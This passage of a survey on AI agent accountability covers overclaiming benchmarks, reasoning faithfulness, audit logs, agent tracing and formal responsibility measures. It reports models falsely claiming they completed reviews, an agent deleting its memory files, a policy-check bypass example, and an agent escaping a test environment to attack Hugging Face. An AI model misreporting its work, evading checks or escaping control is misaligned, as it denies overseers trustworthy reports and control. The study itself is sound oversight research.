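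Smyth and colleagues consider it plausible that grading caused the false claims in OverclaimBench, but they did not test this. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its earlier model o3 made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that merely looked successful. They also cite Højmark and colleagues (2026), whose work suggests that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, including when that means putting task completion ahead of honesty. This evidence makes the explanation credible for some models but doesn't establish it for the false claims in OverclaimBench.

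The same behaviour could arise with a perfect grader. If the training tasks were all short, the models might always have done the work they reported, so there would have been no false claims for training to penalise. The models would start making false claims only later, on a long and tedious task. OverclaimBench can't distinguish this explanation from the first, because both predict false claims when the work takes more effort.

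Smyth and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that it reduced o3's false claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. Nobody has tested the same models without this training, so the result doesn't show that the training is useless. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it skipped half of a tedious one.

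Other false claims may arise because a model describes what it expects to find. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof. In the reports where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The researchers suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the version in the file.

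Delegation is another possible cause of misleading reports, because the main agent may not know what its subagents read. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. This might explain why incomplete reviews were more often misleading when Smyth and colleagues required delegation, but their experiment did not isolate this cause.

### Whether stated reasoning drives the action

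Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. Since at least 2023, researchers have doubted that this reasoning can answer questions like the consultant's about why the agent bought the cheap fare. Turpin and colleagues showed that year that a misleading feature of a question could sway a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer changed when they cut its reasoning short, paraphrased it or added mistakes to it.

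Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and distinguished whether an agent does what it concludes from whether the conclusion follows from its reasoning. Agents nearly always did what they concluded. When they had to state their decision on a labelled line, their action contradicted it in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. When a program instead tried to extract the decision from ordinary prose, the apparent rate of contradiction was 22% to 26%, mostly because the program picked the wrong phrase.

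The conclusions were less dependable. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds, the share of the pot it would have to pay to stay in, at 16.7%. Its stated rule was to raise if its chance of winning exceeded the pot odds by more than five percentage points. Under that rule it should have raised, but it only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

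Of the errors that Wang could classify for this model, a third (218) were of this kind, and all but one of these were too cautious. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut such cases from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Errors of this kind made up only 8% of the errors for another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner.

Wang compared one part of the text with another, so the study can't show what caused a decision. An agent's written reasoning could lead to its action even if something else caused that action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, came closer to identifying the cause by forcing an agent to choose a move immediately at many points in its reasoning. The agent, which used gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid.

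The preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify where the text indicated a definite choice of move, and the preference had settled before that point in all but one. Much of the later text therefore appeared to lead up to a choice that had already been made.

When Okcu and colleagues replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, though, its choice tended to follow the new text. What the model writes can therefore influence what it does, even if it doesn't announce a decision at the moment it makes one. The study tested a single, fairly small model on one fixed grid, so the halfway point may not carry over to other agents.

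Agents also report their own condition, such as being stuck or confident. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026), four models tried to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, and rated their strain from 1 to 7 at each step. They could also use a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and giving them a fresh start. After they used it, their average rating fell by 1.17 points, although the tool did nothing to help them submit the data.

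The ratings did not track the models' progress. In two of the four models, the tool's description still affected the ratings when the instructions said to base them only on whether the submissions were succeeding. The ratings might accurately reflect some internal state that the description had changed, though Szeider does not assume that the models feel anything.

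## Logs, identities and disclosure

The consultant's agent told her that both bookings were refundable. She can check this without relying on the agent's word if the software around it logged every page it opened and every payment it made. The log would show a search for flights and a payment of €380, but no visit to the page with the fare conditions.

Third parties are in a weaker position. A hotel can see that short-lived holds keep tying up its rooms, but it may not know that software placed the holds, or whose software it was.

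### From flight recorders to agent logs

The idea of an independent record for robots comes from aviation. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously store its sensor readings and internal status. They argued that investigators need such a record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without one. According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), the project behind the idea has since built and tested recorders for robots including the e-puck and the MIRO, and drafted an open standard.

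IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, grades a system separately for five groups who need information about it: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and other expert advisers. Each grade runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. For users, the lower levels require documentation and training. At level 3 a user can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. A robot that has an excellent recorder but can't answer questions could score well for investigators and badly for users. The standard leaves others to decide which level a particular product needs.

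Recording is easier for a language-model agent than for a robot, because ordinary software already handles every tool call. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents, unlike human ones, can be designed to produce detailed records automatically. Agents differ in how much they show users. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found that ten showed users a detailed trace of their actions and six showed only summarised reasoning.

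The software around an agent records each tool call and what the tool returned, but any reasoning logged beside the call is text the model wrote, so it is only the agent's own account. The log also needs to be kept where the agent can't change or delete it. One of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* deleted its own memory files, so it could presumably have deleted a log too.

### What an auditor has to establish

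*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor must be able to establish: what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Even a long log can leave any of these unclear. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent bypassed the check.

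One missing log field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the deployer requires the agent to get approval before it buys a non-refundable ticket. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor who finds the €380 purchase cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule. Nian and colleagues call this outcome undecidable, and recording thousands more events without that field would not change it.

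They grade the protection of the evidence on four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign.
- Level 1: the system only adds entries and does not allow anyone to delete or reorder them.
- Level 2: each entry is tied to the one before it by a hash, a short code computed from the contents, so changing an old entry breaks the links after it.
- Level 3: digital signatures also let an outsider verify the entries.

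A signature added later doesn't show whether the log was changed before signing. Even at level 3, a deployer that holds the signing key could rewrite the log and sign it again, unless someone else has kept a copy of the earlier codes. This matters because the deployer may be a party to the dispute.

### Where the chain of responsibility breaks

Responsibility is hardest to trace when agents delegate. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a user's agent A passes a task to agent B, which picks a third-party skill, a packaged add-on that tells an agent how to do something. The skill calls an outside service, which returns sensitive data. The log records that agent B called the service, but not that agent A started the task or that agent B chose the skill at runtime. An investigator would therefore trace the call no further than agent B.

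They propose two measures of how much of the chain a log preserves. For each action *s*, let ρ(*s*) be the true chain of parties, starting with whoever carried out the action and going back to the original principal. Let ρ̂(*s*) be the part that the log recovers before the first gap. With *n* relevant actions:

- Attribution completeness = (number of actions for which ρ̂(*s*) is the whole of ρ(*s*)) / *n*
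- Attribution chain depth = (sum of the lengths of ρ̂(*s*)) / *n*

Here is a made-up log of the Lisbon trip, in which the consultant's agent A delegates the hotel to agent B:

| Action | True chain | Recovered from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A pays for the flight | A, consultant | Both (2 of 2) |
| Agent B searches for hotels | B, A, consultant | All (3 of 3) |
| The skill requests three rooms | skill, B, A, consultant | skill, B (2 of 4) |
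| The booking service holds the rooms | service, skill, B, A, consultant | service (1 of 5) |

The log is enough to recover the whole chain for two of the four actions, so completeness is 2/4 = 0.5. Depth is (2 + 3 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2. In the last row, the log might also contain the consultant's name from her payment card, but this would not raise the score because the skill is missing in between.

Depth means little without the true average, which here is 3.5, because a perfect log of four actions like the first one would also have a depth of 2. Both measures also require knowing the true chains, which a developer testing a logging system can arrange but an investigator usually can't. Even with a complete chain, which shows who took part, an investigator still has to find out who made the mistake.

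Nian and colleagues' evidence that good logging is practical comes from Aegis, a program built by members of their team. Aegis checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But it records the immediate executor much better than the delegation behind it, so it would probably leave gaps like those in the table. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully audited any deployed system.

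If the log is missing, it may still be possible to reconstruct part of the chain from the agents' writing. Another of the team's methods hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly. The method can't recover actions such as a payment or a room hold, because they leave no text.

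### Whose agent it was

The consultant's log doesn't help the hotel, which has no access to it. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) assess three measures that could give outsiders more information: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An identifier could be as simple as an extra line in each request an agent sends to a website. It might reveal only that an agent sent the request, or it might identify the particular agent and link to an "agent card" that names its developer, deployer and user and lists its permissions. The hotel could then refuse agents without a card and allow the others one room each. This would give the other travellers some protection whether or not the consultant chose to protect them.

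Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and doesn't require anyone to store them. A deployer could pause a suspicious purchase until the user confirms it, as banks do. Because the software has to decide immediately, this works best for clear rules such as spending limits. Monitoring many agents together could also catch behavior that is only a small nuisance when one agent does it. For example, a thousand agents each holding three hotel rooms could make a city look fully booked.

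Few agents identify themselves in a way that a website can verify. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents they studied published stable technical details by which a website could recognise their traffic, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user. Human assistants don't have to tell every shop whom they work for, but agents can act much faster than they can, for example by placing holds at forty hotels in a minute.

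### Tracing an agent through its model's logs

Sometimes an agent does harm and carries no identifier. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test. Neither had a standard way to connect the two, as Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, recount. They propose a protocol for such cases, which for the hotel would work like this:

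1. The hotel reports the holds to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places an unusual reference code in a message that the agent will read, and notes the time.
3. It asks the company that hosts the agent's model to search its logs for the code within a narrow period around that time.
4. The company finds the session and the customer account behind it. It can then warn the customer, suspend the account, or release the name if the law requires it.

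The agent's owner doesn't have to cooperate or register in advance. In tests on conversations and hacking exercises, the search found every code that reached the model. The main difficulty was getting the code to the model, because an agent's software often trims or summarises a web page first. Codes in visible text were more likely to get through than codes in hidden parts of the page.

An owner who wants to avoid detection can strip out anything that looks like a code. In that case, the authorised body marks the message with a secret combination of ordinary features, such as a topic and a tone, and the company looks for sessions that contain enough of them. With five features in a conversation and three required for a match, the search found 96.4% of the marked conversations, but it also matched 1.5% of the unmarked ones. If 10,000 conversations were active in the period searched, about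 150 unmarked ones would match. A stricter setting, with nine features and six required, would reduce that to about 20, but it found only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues sensibly treat the result as a ranked list for people to review, since suspending every account on it would mostly punish innocent customers. Owners can make the search less effective still by rewriting everything their agents read, though this tends to make the agents worse at their tasks.

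The protocol assumes that a company hosts the model, keeps logs and searches them honestly, and that somebody can get a message to the agent. It doesn't cover people who run a downloaded model on their own computer, because they leave no such logs.

Chan and colleagues suggest other checkpoints for these agents. Cloud computing companies could notice very large deployments, and banks could refuse agents that have no trusted identifier. Neither checkpoint would do much about a single agent that runs on a home computer and uses websites as a person would.

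### Anonymous until a court asks

If every agent carried its owner's name, every hotel and airline would learn who was asking. A management consultant might reasonably not want strangers to know which cities she is visiting before a merger. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system, which some of them helped to build, that hides the name from businesses but keeps it available to the legal authorities. It divides the necessary knowledge between two government bodies:

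1. The agent's owner proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service gives the State Information Center a reference number and confirms that the person is real, but withholds the name.
2. The Center links that number to the owner's agent and issues a credential that contains neither the name nor the number.
3. The agent uses the credential to prove to a hotel that a verified person stands behind it, and the hotel keeps the proof.
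4. If the agent does harm, a legal authority can compel the Center to hand over the number and then compel the Ministry to match it to a name.

The Ministry doesn't know which agents a person has, and the Center doesn't know who owns each agent. Hotels could pool their records to profile one agent's bookings, but the credentials would not give them its owner's name. The system also works for agents that people run on their own computers, which the search of company logs can't reach. But registration is voluntary, and people have little reason to sign up unless the services they want require a credential.

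The main weakness is that both bodies belong to the same state, which can compel both. He and colleagues acknowledge that only law and procedure prevent an improper request, and concede that a cryptographic design, in which several parties must combine their keys before anyone can recover a name, would resist abuse better. They leave others to judge whether the Chinese courts restrain the authorities enough to justify the system, although the answer largely determines whether an owner should trust it.

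Dividing the knowledge also makes abuse harder to detect. Each body may log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the logs to check a whole trace, and the system doesn't notify people when someone identifies them. A victim such as the hotel can't trace an agent itself, and the authorities may not investigate over three empty rooms. A criminal can pay someone else to register, and since the identity check happens only once, that person can then register any number of agents. He and colleagues wrote before the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so they have no evidence on how often any of this happens.

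### What developers publish

All these methods apply to a particular agent or incident. Somebody choosing an agent needs to know in advance how it behaves and how well its developer has tested it. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of their 30 agents, as of the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, testing and social impact, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of those 240 entries.

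The gaps were largest for agents sold to businesses, with 66% of their entries empty, and smallest for chat products, with 44% empty. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in only one. Nine of the 30 agents had public capability test results, but 25 had no published results from internal safety tests.

Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model. The consultant can't learn from a report on the model whether her agent will ask before it pays, because that depends on the product's tools and permissions.

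A developer with an empty entry may have done testing but kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A year earlier, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had also found ample information about what agents could do and little about safety. The two editions selected agents differently, so they don't show whether disclosure is improving.

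### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Platforms that businesses use to build their own agents generally left this disclosure to the business.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers (usually the developers) to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction starts. The duty does not cover cases where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person, or some uses in law enforcement. It has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted that summer postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but did not move this date. The Index describes the situation before the duty applied, so it can't show whether companies comply.

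The disclosure duty in Article 50 covers only part of what agents do. If the consultant's agent emails a hotel receptionist, the receptionist should learn that an AI wrote the message. If the agent fills in the hotel's web form or negotiates with the hotel's own agent, it isn't interacting directly with a person, so the duty probably doesn't apply. Article 50 also doesn't require an agent to reveal whose it is.

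### Privacy, secrecy, cost and unread logs

Privacy is the most serious objection to detailed logs. A full record of the consultant's agent would show where she goes, whom she meets and what she can afford. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could abuse such records, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because their activity passes through a few companies. They suggest limiting access, so that a regulator might see only totals, and an investigator would need a compelling reason to see a named person's records. This reduces the risk of snooping, but a thief could still steal the full log. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with the European data protection principle that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need, but they do not work out a solution.

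Keeping less data also makes problems harder to investigate. Some companies that host models promise business customers not to keep logs. Chan and colleagues report that Google, under its version of this promise, still kept them for 72 hours. If a hotel took a week to report its problem, the logs would already be gone.

Those promises exist partly to protect trade secrets, since a log of an agent's work may contain its user's confidential documents. Developers may also worry that rivals will learn how their agents work. These are fair reasons not to publish a log, but they do not justify withholding it from an investigator who is bound to secrecy. They justify the empty entries in the Index even less, because a developer can publish the results of safety tests without revealing how its product works.

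The overhead of recording is a smaller problem if 8.3 milliseconds per call is typical. Storing the records for years and making different companies' logs compatible could add much more overhead, but Nian and colleagues didn't measure either.

Software can do most of the log reading, which partly answers the last objection, that nobody will read the logs. *Governing AI Agents* observes that agents work too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring, and participants in studies of oversight found even a single agent's trace too long. Software did most of the reading for the 1,140 runs in OverclaimBench, and a deployer could similarly use it to flag every non-refundable purchase by an agent that had never opened the fare conditions. The software would find only what someone had thought to look for, and a person would still have to act on the results.

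## Formal measures of how responsible each agent is

Even a complete log of the Lisbon booking would not show how responsible each party was for the lost €380. Researchers in causality, logic and game theory have tried to work this out mathematically. They take as given who was involved, what each could have done and what would have followed, and calculate a number that describes each agent's part in the outcome. The calculation does not cover whether a machine can deserve blame.

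### When no single act was necessary

The simplest test is but-for causation, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. By this test, the consultant, her agent and the airline's agent all caused the loss, since any of them could have prevented it.

The but-for test fails when any one of several acts would have been enough to cause the outcome. Suppose a hotel has one room left and two travel agents ask to hold it within the same second. The first request gets the room, and a traveller who looks a minute later finds the hotel full. If either agent had not asked, the other would have got the room. Neither request passes the test, so the lack of a room for the traveller seems to have no cause.

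Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* starts from two cases. In the first, a standard example in philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so her throw made no difference to whether the bottle broke. In the second, all eleven voters choose Mr B, so no single vote changed the result.

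They use a definition of causation that Halpern had developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It requires a causal model, which here is a set of variables linked by equations. For example, either lightning (*L*) or a dropped match (*M*) could start a forest fire (*F*). If 1 means that something happened and 0 that it did not, the equation for the fire is *F* = max(*L*, *M*). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the equation is *F* = min(*L*, *M*).

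Roughly, an act is a cause in this framework if the outcome would have depended on it after some changes to the other variables. In the 11–0 vote, switching any five votes makes the result 6–5, and each of the six remaining votes for Mr B is then decisive, so all eleven votes are causes of his victory. The full definition adds a condition that rules out Billy's throw as a cause, provided the model records whose rock hit the bottle.

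### How far each act was from being decisive

Chockler and Halpern turn this idea into a degree of responsibility. If an act is not a cause of the outcome, its degree is 0. If it is a cause, its degree is

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. For the vote of eleven:

- At 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so *k* = 0 and the degree is 1. The five losing votes have degree 0.
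- At 11–0, five other votes must change first, so *k* = 5 and the degree is 1/6.

If the vote were 1001–0, each voter's degree of responsibility would be only 1/501. In the forest fire example, the lightning and the match each have degree 1 if the fire needed both, and 1/2 if either was enough.

The degree of responsibility measures how close an act came to being decisive. Several acts can be fully decisive at once, so the degrees don't have to add up to 1. In a 6–5 vote, the six winning voters each have degree 1, for a total of 6. The measure can't rank the three parties in the Lisbon case, because all of them have degree 1.

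The degree of responsibility may be more useful to a designer than to a judge. Chockler and Halpern point out that if a component has degree 1, its failure alone would change the outcome. If three separate checks would each have caught a non-refundable fare, each has degree 1/3 for catching it, and the system still works when any two fail.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and gives an example that shows why. Two voters, one controlling eight votes and the other three, both support Mr B. If neither can split their votes, only the larger voter is a cause of his victory. If they can split them, the smaller voter becomes a cause too, with degree 1/2, because one change to the larger voter's choice, such as a 4–4 split, makes the smaller voter decisive. The degree would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the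 larger had a thousand.

One alternative is to count how many of the possible changes make the smaller voter decisive. Of the eight other ways the larger voter could have divided the votes, three do, which gives 3/8. Another is to give each variable a weight, but someone has to choose the weights. Halpern cites experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which people judged responsibility in roughly the original way. Later work with Ro'i Zultan suggested that people also consider how many ways there are to reach a situation where the act is decisive. These experiments are evidence of how people judge responsibility, but those judgments may be poor.

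### What the agent knew, and what else it could have done

The degree of responsibility ignores what an agent knew. To include it, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame. They list the situations that the agent thought possible before it acted, and average its degree of responsibility over them:

blame = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation)

In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the other nine have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each marksman thought he had a one in ten chance of having the live bullets, so each has degree of blame 1/10.

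We can do the same calculation for the Lisbon ticket with made-up numbers. Suppose the consultant's agent believed there was a 10% chance that the fare was non-refundable and, independently, a 20% chance that the trip would fall through. Buying the ticket leads to a loss only if both are true, in which case the agent's degree of responsibility is 1. Its blame is therefore 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If it had read the fare conditions, it would have known that the fare was non-refundable, and its blame for buying the ticket would have been 0.2.

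An agent's degree of blame depends heavily on whether it is calculated from the beliefs the agent had or those it should have had. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Based on the doctor's own beliefs, the blame is zero. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known, since the danger is well documented, and should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The formula works with either set of beliefs but doesn't determine which to use.

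It is also unclear what a language-model agent actually believed. Nobody records its probabilities, and its own statements about them may be unreliable. An investigator would probably have to ask what the agent should have believed, given the pages it could have opened.

Even an agent that foresaw the harm may have had a good reason to risk it. In 2018 Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a measure of blameworthiness that takes into account what the agent would have had to give up to act otherwise. This seems right. Asking the consultant about refunds would have taken a few seconds, so the time needed is a poor excuse for not asking. If the only refundable ticket had cost €2,000, her agent would have had a much better excuse for not buying it.

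Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, define excuses without putting a number on the cost. In their account, an accuser names another strategy that would have prevented the outcome. The agent has an excuse unless that strategy would have been at least as good whatever the other agents did. The agent therefore has an excuse for not buying the €450 ticket, because it would have wasted €70 if the meeting had gone ahead. If another airline had offered the same trip for €380 with refunds, the agent would have had no excuse.

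They also consider agents with several aims. Suppose a cleaning robot could have watered the plants or emptied the bins but not both, and did neither. An accuser could fairly blame it for either failure, but not for both together. Similarly, the consultant can't hold her agent responsible for failing to find a fare that was both the cheapest and refundable if no such fare existed.

### Groups that could have prevented the outcome

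A second line of research starts from what agents were able to do. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2018) call a group blamable for an outcome if the outcome happened and the group had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did.

One example is a real case from California, in which a four-year-old boy found his grandfather's gun and accidentally killed his two-year-old cousin. In the model, the grandfather can hide the gun or leave it out. Leaving it out did not make the girl's death certain, but hiding it would have prevented her death, so the grandfather is blamable.

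This test is stricter than the but-for test in one way. In a 6–5 vote, each winning voter could have changed the result, given how the others voted. But no voter could have guaranteed Mr B's defeat alone, so no single voter is blamable, though any group of six is. The test also counts too many groups as blamable, because a blamable group stays blamable no matter who joins it. For example, the grandfather and a stranger in another town are blamable together. Later definitions avoid this by counting only minimal groups, those that would lose the power to prevent the outcome if any member left.

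A group may also have had a winning strategy without being able to know which one it was. Suppose an agent must choose between two fares whose conditions are hidden until it pays, and it picks the non-refundable one over the refundable one. It had a strategy that would have avoided the loss, but could have chosen it only by luck. Vahid Yazdanpanah and colleagues extended the strategic approach to agents with incomplete information in 2019. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) object that this earlier definition still doesn't properly account for what the agents knew. They argue that responsibility under it depends only on whether another strategy would have worked from the agents' actual situation, so an agent can act the same way on the same knowledge and be responsible in one case but not in another.

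Baier and colleagues describe the agents' choices as a game tree, in which each branch is a choice and each path from the root is one way that events could unfold. The tree also records which situations an agent can't tell apart. They then define three kinds of responsibility, each for minimal groups:

- **Forward:** before anything happened, the group had a strategy that was certain to prevent the outcome.
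- **Strategic backward:** at some point in the actual course of events, the group could still have made sure of preventing the outcome, given what it knew.
- **Causal backward:** the group would have prevented the outcome by acting differently, with everyone else's strategies held fixed, whether or not it could have known this.

The agent that picked the wrong fare is responsible only in the causal sense. Baier and colleagues also prove a link between forward and backward responsibility. A group has forward responsibility exactly when, for every course of events that ends in the outcome, it contains a strategically responsible group, and no smaller group has this property.

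Causal backward responsibility applies the but-for test to groups, which gives a different solution to the problem of the last hotel room. The two requests pass the test together but not separately, so the two agents are equally responsible. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, only the agent whose request arrived first would be responsible. Baier and colleagues defend their answer with the example of two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment, neither knowing of the other. They would hold both assassins responsible, since whose bullet arrives first is a matter of physics. For the hotel room, I think most people would find Baier and colleagues' answer a fairer judgement of the agents' conduct, and Halpern and Pearl's a more accurate account of who got the room.

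Baier and colleagues assume that the members of a group share everything they know and act as one, which can overstate what the group is able to do. Under that assumption, the consultant's agent and the airline's agent could have avoided the loss together, but they worked for parties with opposing interests and had little reason to share information.

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects this work more closely to causal models. It gives a method for turning a causal model into a game in which agents move in the order that the model's equations imply. The paper proves that a group's acts are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group has a strategy that would have avoided the outcome, provided everyone else follows the causal model.

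Kerkhove and colleagues give the example of a car with a distracted driver approaching an obstacle. A detection system signals to the driving assistant, which brakes. The car would have crashed if the detection system had not sent the signal or the assistant had not responded to it, so each is a but-for cause of the safe outcome. In the game, each has a strategy that leads to a crash. The result also extends to Halpern and Pearl's wider definition of cause, but an investigator using that definition must already know which other variables to hold fixed. The method also assumes that nothing happens by chance and that no two variables depend on each other.

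### Dividing responsibility by the Shapley value

If somebody has to split a €380 bill, it helps to have shares that add up to one. Baier and colleagues calculate them with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation. It imagines the agents joining a group one at a time and credits each with the difference it makes on joining. An agent's share is its average credit over all possible orders:

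share of *i* = (1/*n*!) Σ [*g*(group after *i* joins) − *g*(group before *i* joins)]

Here *n* is the number of agents, and the sum is over all *n*! orders. The function *g* is 1 if the group contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise.

One of their examples involves three prison guards, and it works equally well with three travel agents, A, B and C, that share an account. The outcome is the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. B and C can buy the ticket together if B puts it in the basket and C confirms the basket. A moves last, after seeing what the others did, and can buy the ticket directly. The purchase is sure to be prevented only if A and either B or C hold back. The table shows which agent, when added to a group, makes that group able to prevent the purchase.

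| Order of joining | Agent that completes the group |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the group in four of the six orders, so its forward share is 4/6 = 2/3. B and C each have 1/6.

The shares change once the agents have acted. Suppose B puts the ticket in the basket, C does not confirm it, and A buys it directly. At that last moment, A could have prevented the purchase on its own, so its strategic backward share is 1. The causal shares depend on what A would have done if B had not put the ticket in the basket. If A would have bought the ticket anyway, its causal share is also 1. If A bought it only because it was in the basket, then B could also have prevented the purchase, and A and B each have a causal share of 1/2.

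Chockler and Halpern's measure gives different results from these forward shares. Baier and colleagues translate it into their setting as one divided by the size of the smallest responsible group that the agent belongs to. For each of the three agents, the smallest such group has two members, so all three have degree 1/2, even though A is needed to prevent the purchase.

The vote of eleven shows a wider disagreement. The shares in this table follow from Baier and colleagues' definitions, for a secret ballot.

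| Measure | Winning voter at 6–5 | Losing voter at 6–5 | Each voter at 11–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Causal backward share | 1/6 | 0 | 1/11 |
| Strategic backward share | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/11 |

The last row gives people who voted against Mr B as much responsibility for his victory as people who voted for him. This is because any six voters could have guaranteed his defeat, and some groups of six include people who voted against him. The result makes sense as a measure of power over the outcome but is absurd as a measure of what each voter did, for which the causal share is clearly better.

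The causal share has its own weakness, because it shrinks as a group grows. At 501–500 each winning voter would have a share of 1/501, although each could have changed the result alone. A deployer could quote its agents' shares to make them look harmless while a critic quoted their degrees of responsibility, and both would be calculating correctly. In the Lisbon case the consultant, her agent and the airline's agent each have a causal share of 1/3. These shares at least add up to one ticket, but they still don't distinguish between the three.

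### When the outcome depends on chance

All these examples assume that the same choices always lead to the same result. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) drops that assumption. Two driverless cars approach a junction in snow. If neither stops, they crash. A car that brakes may still slide into the junction, with a probability of 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. In fact neither car brakes, so they crash.

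Mu and Najib take each possible group of cars, keep its members' actions as they actually happened, and let the other cars act in whatever way best avoids a crash.

| Cars kept to not braking | Lowest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 only | 0.6 |
| Car 2 only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The Shapley value then averages the difference that each car makes over the two orders of joining:

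- Car 1: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Car 2: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The total is 0.88 rather than 1 because even two careful cars would have had a 0.12 chance of crashing, and nobody is responsible for that part. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, each would have had a responsibility of zero.

Mu and Najib prove that their measure has several properties that people expect of a fair division. Two agents that make the same contribution get the same amount, an agent that makes no difference gets nothing, and the amounts add up to the avoidable part of the risk.

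Car 1 is more responsible because its braking would have helped more. That is a reasonable way to judge what happens at the junction, but it means a manufacturer could reduce its cars' responsibility by fitting worse brakes. The problem is that the model starts too late. If it started with the choice of brakes, or with the decision to drive in snow, it could also assign responsibility for that decision.

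An agent can also use such measures before it acts. Mu and Najib show how to calculate stable strategies for agents that weigh their rewards against the responsibility they would incur. For example, a car that did this would give up some speed to avoid responsibility for a crash. Parker and colleagues similarly study how an agent can choose a strategy that keeps its anticipated responsibility low. This is easier than assigning responsibility afterwards, because an agent planning ahead can consider everything the others might do without having to find out what they actually would have done.

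### The cost of an exact answer

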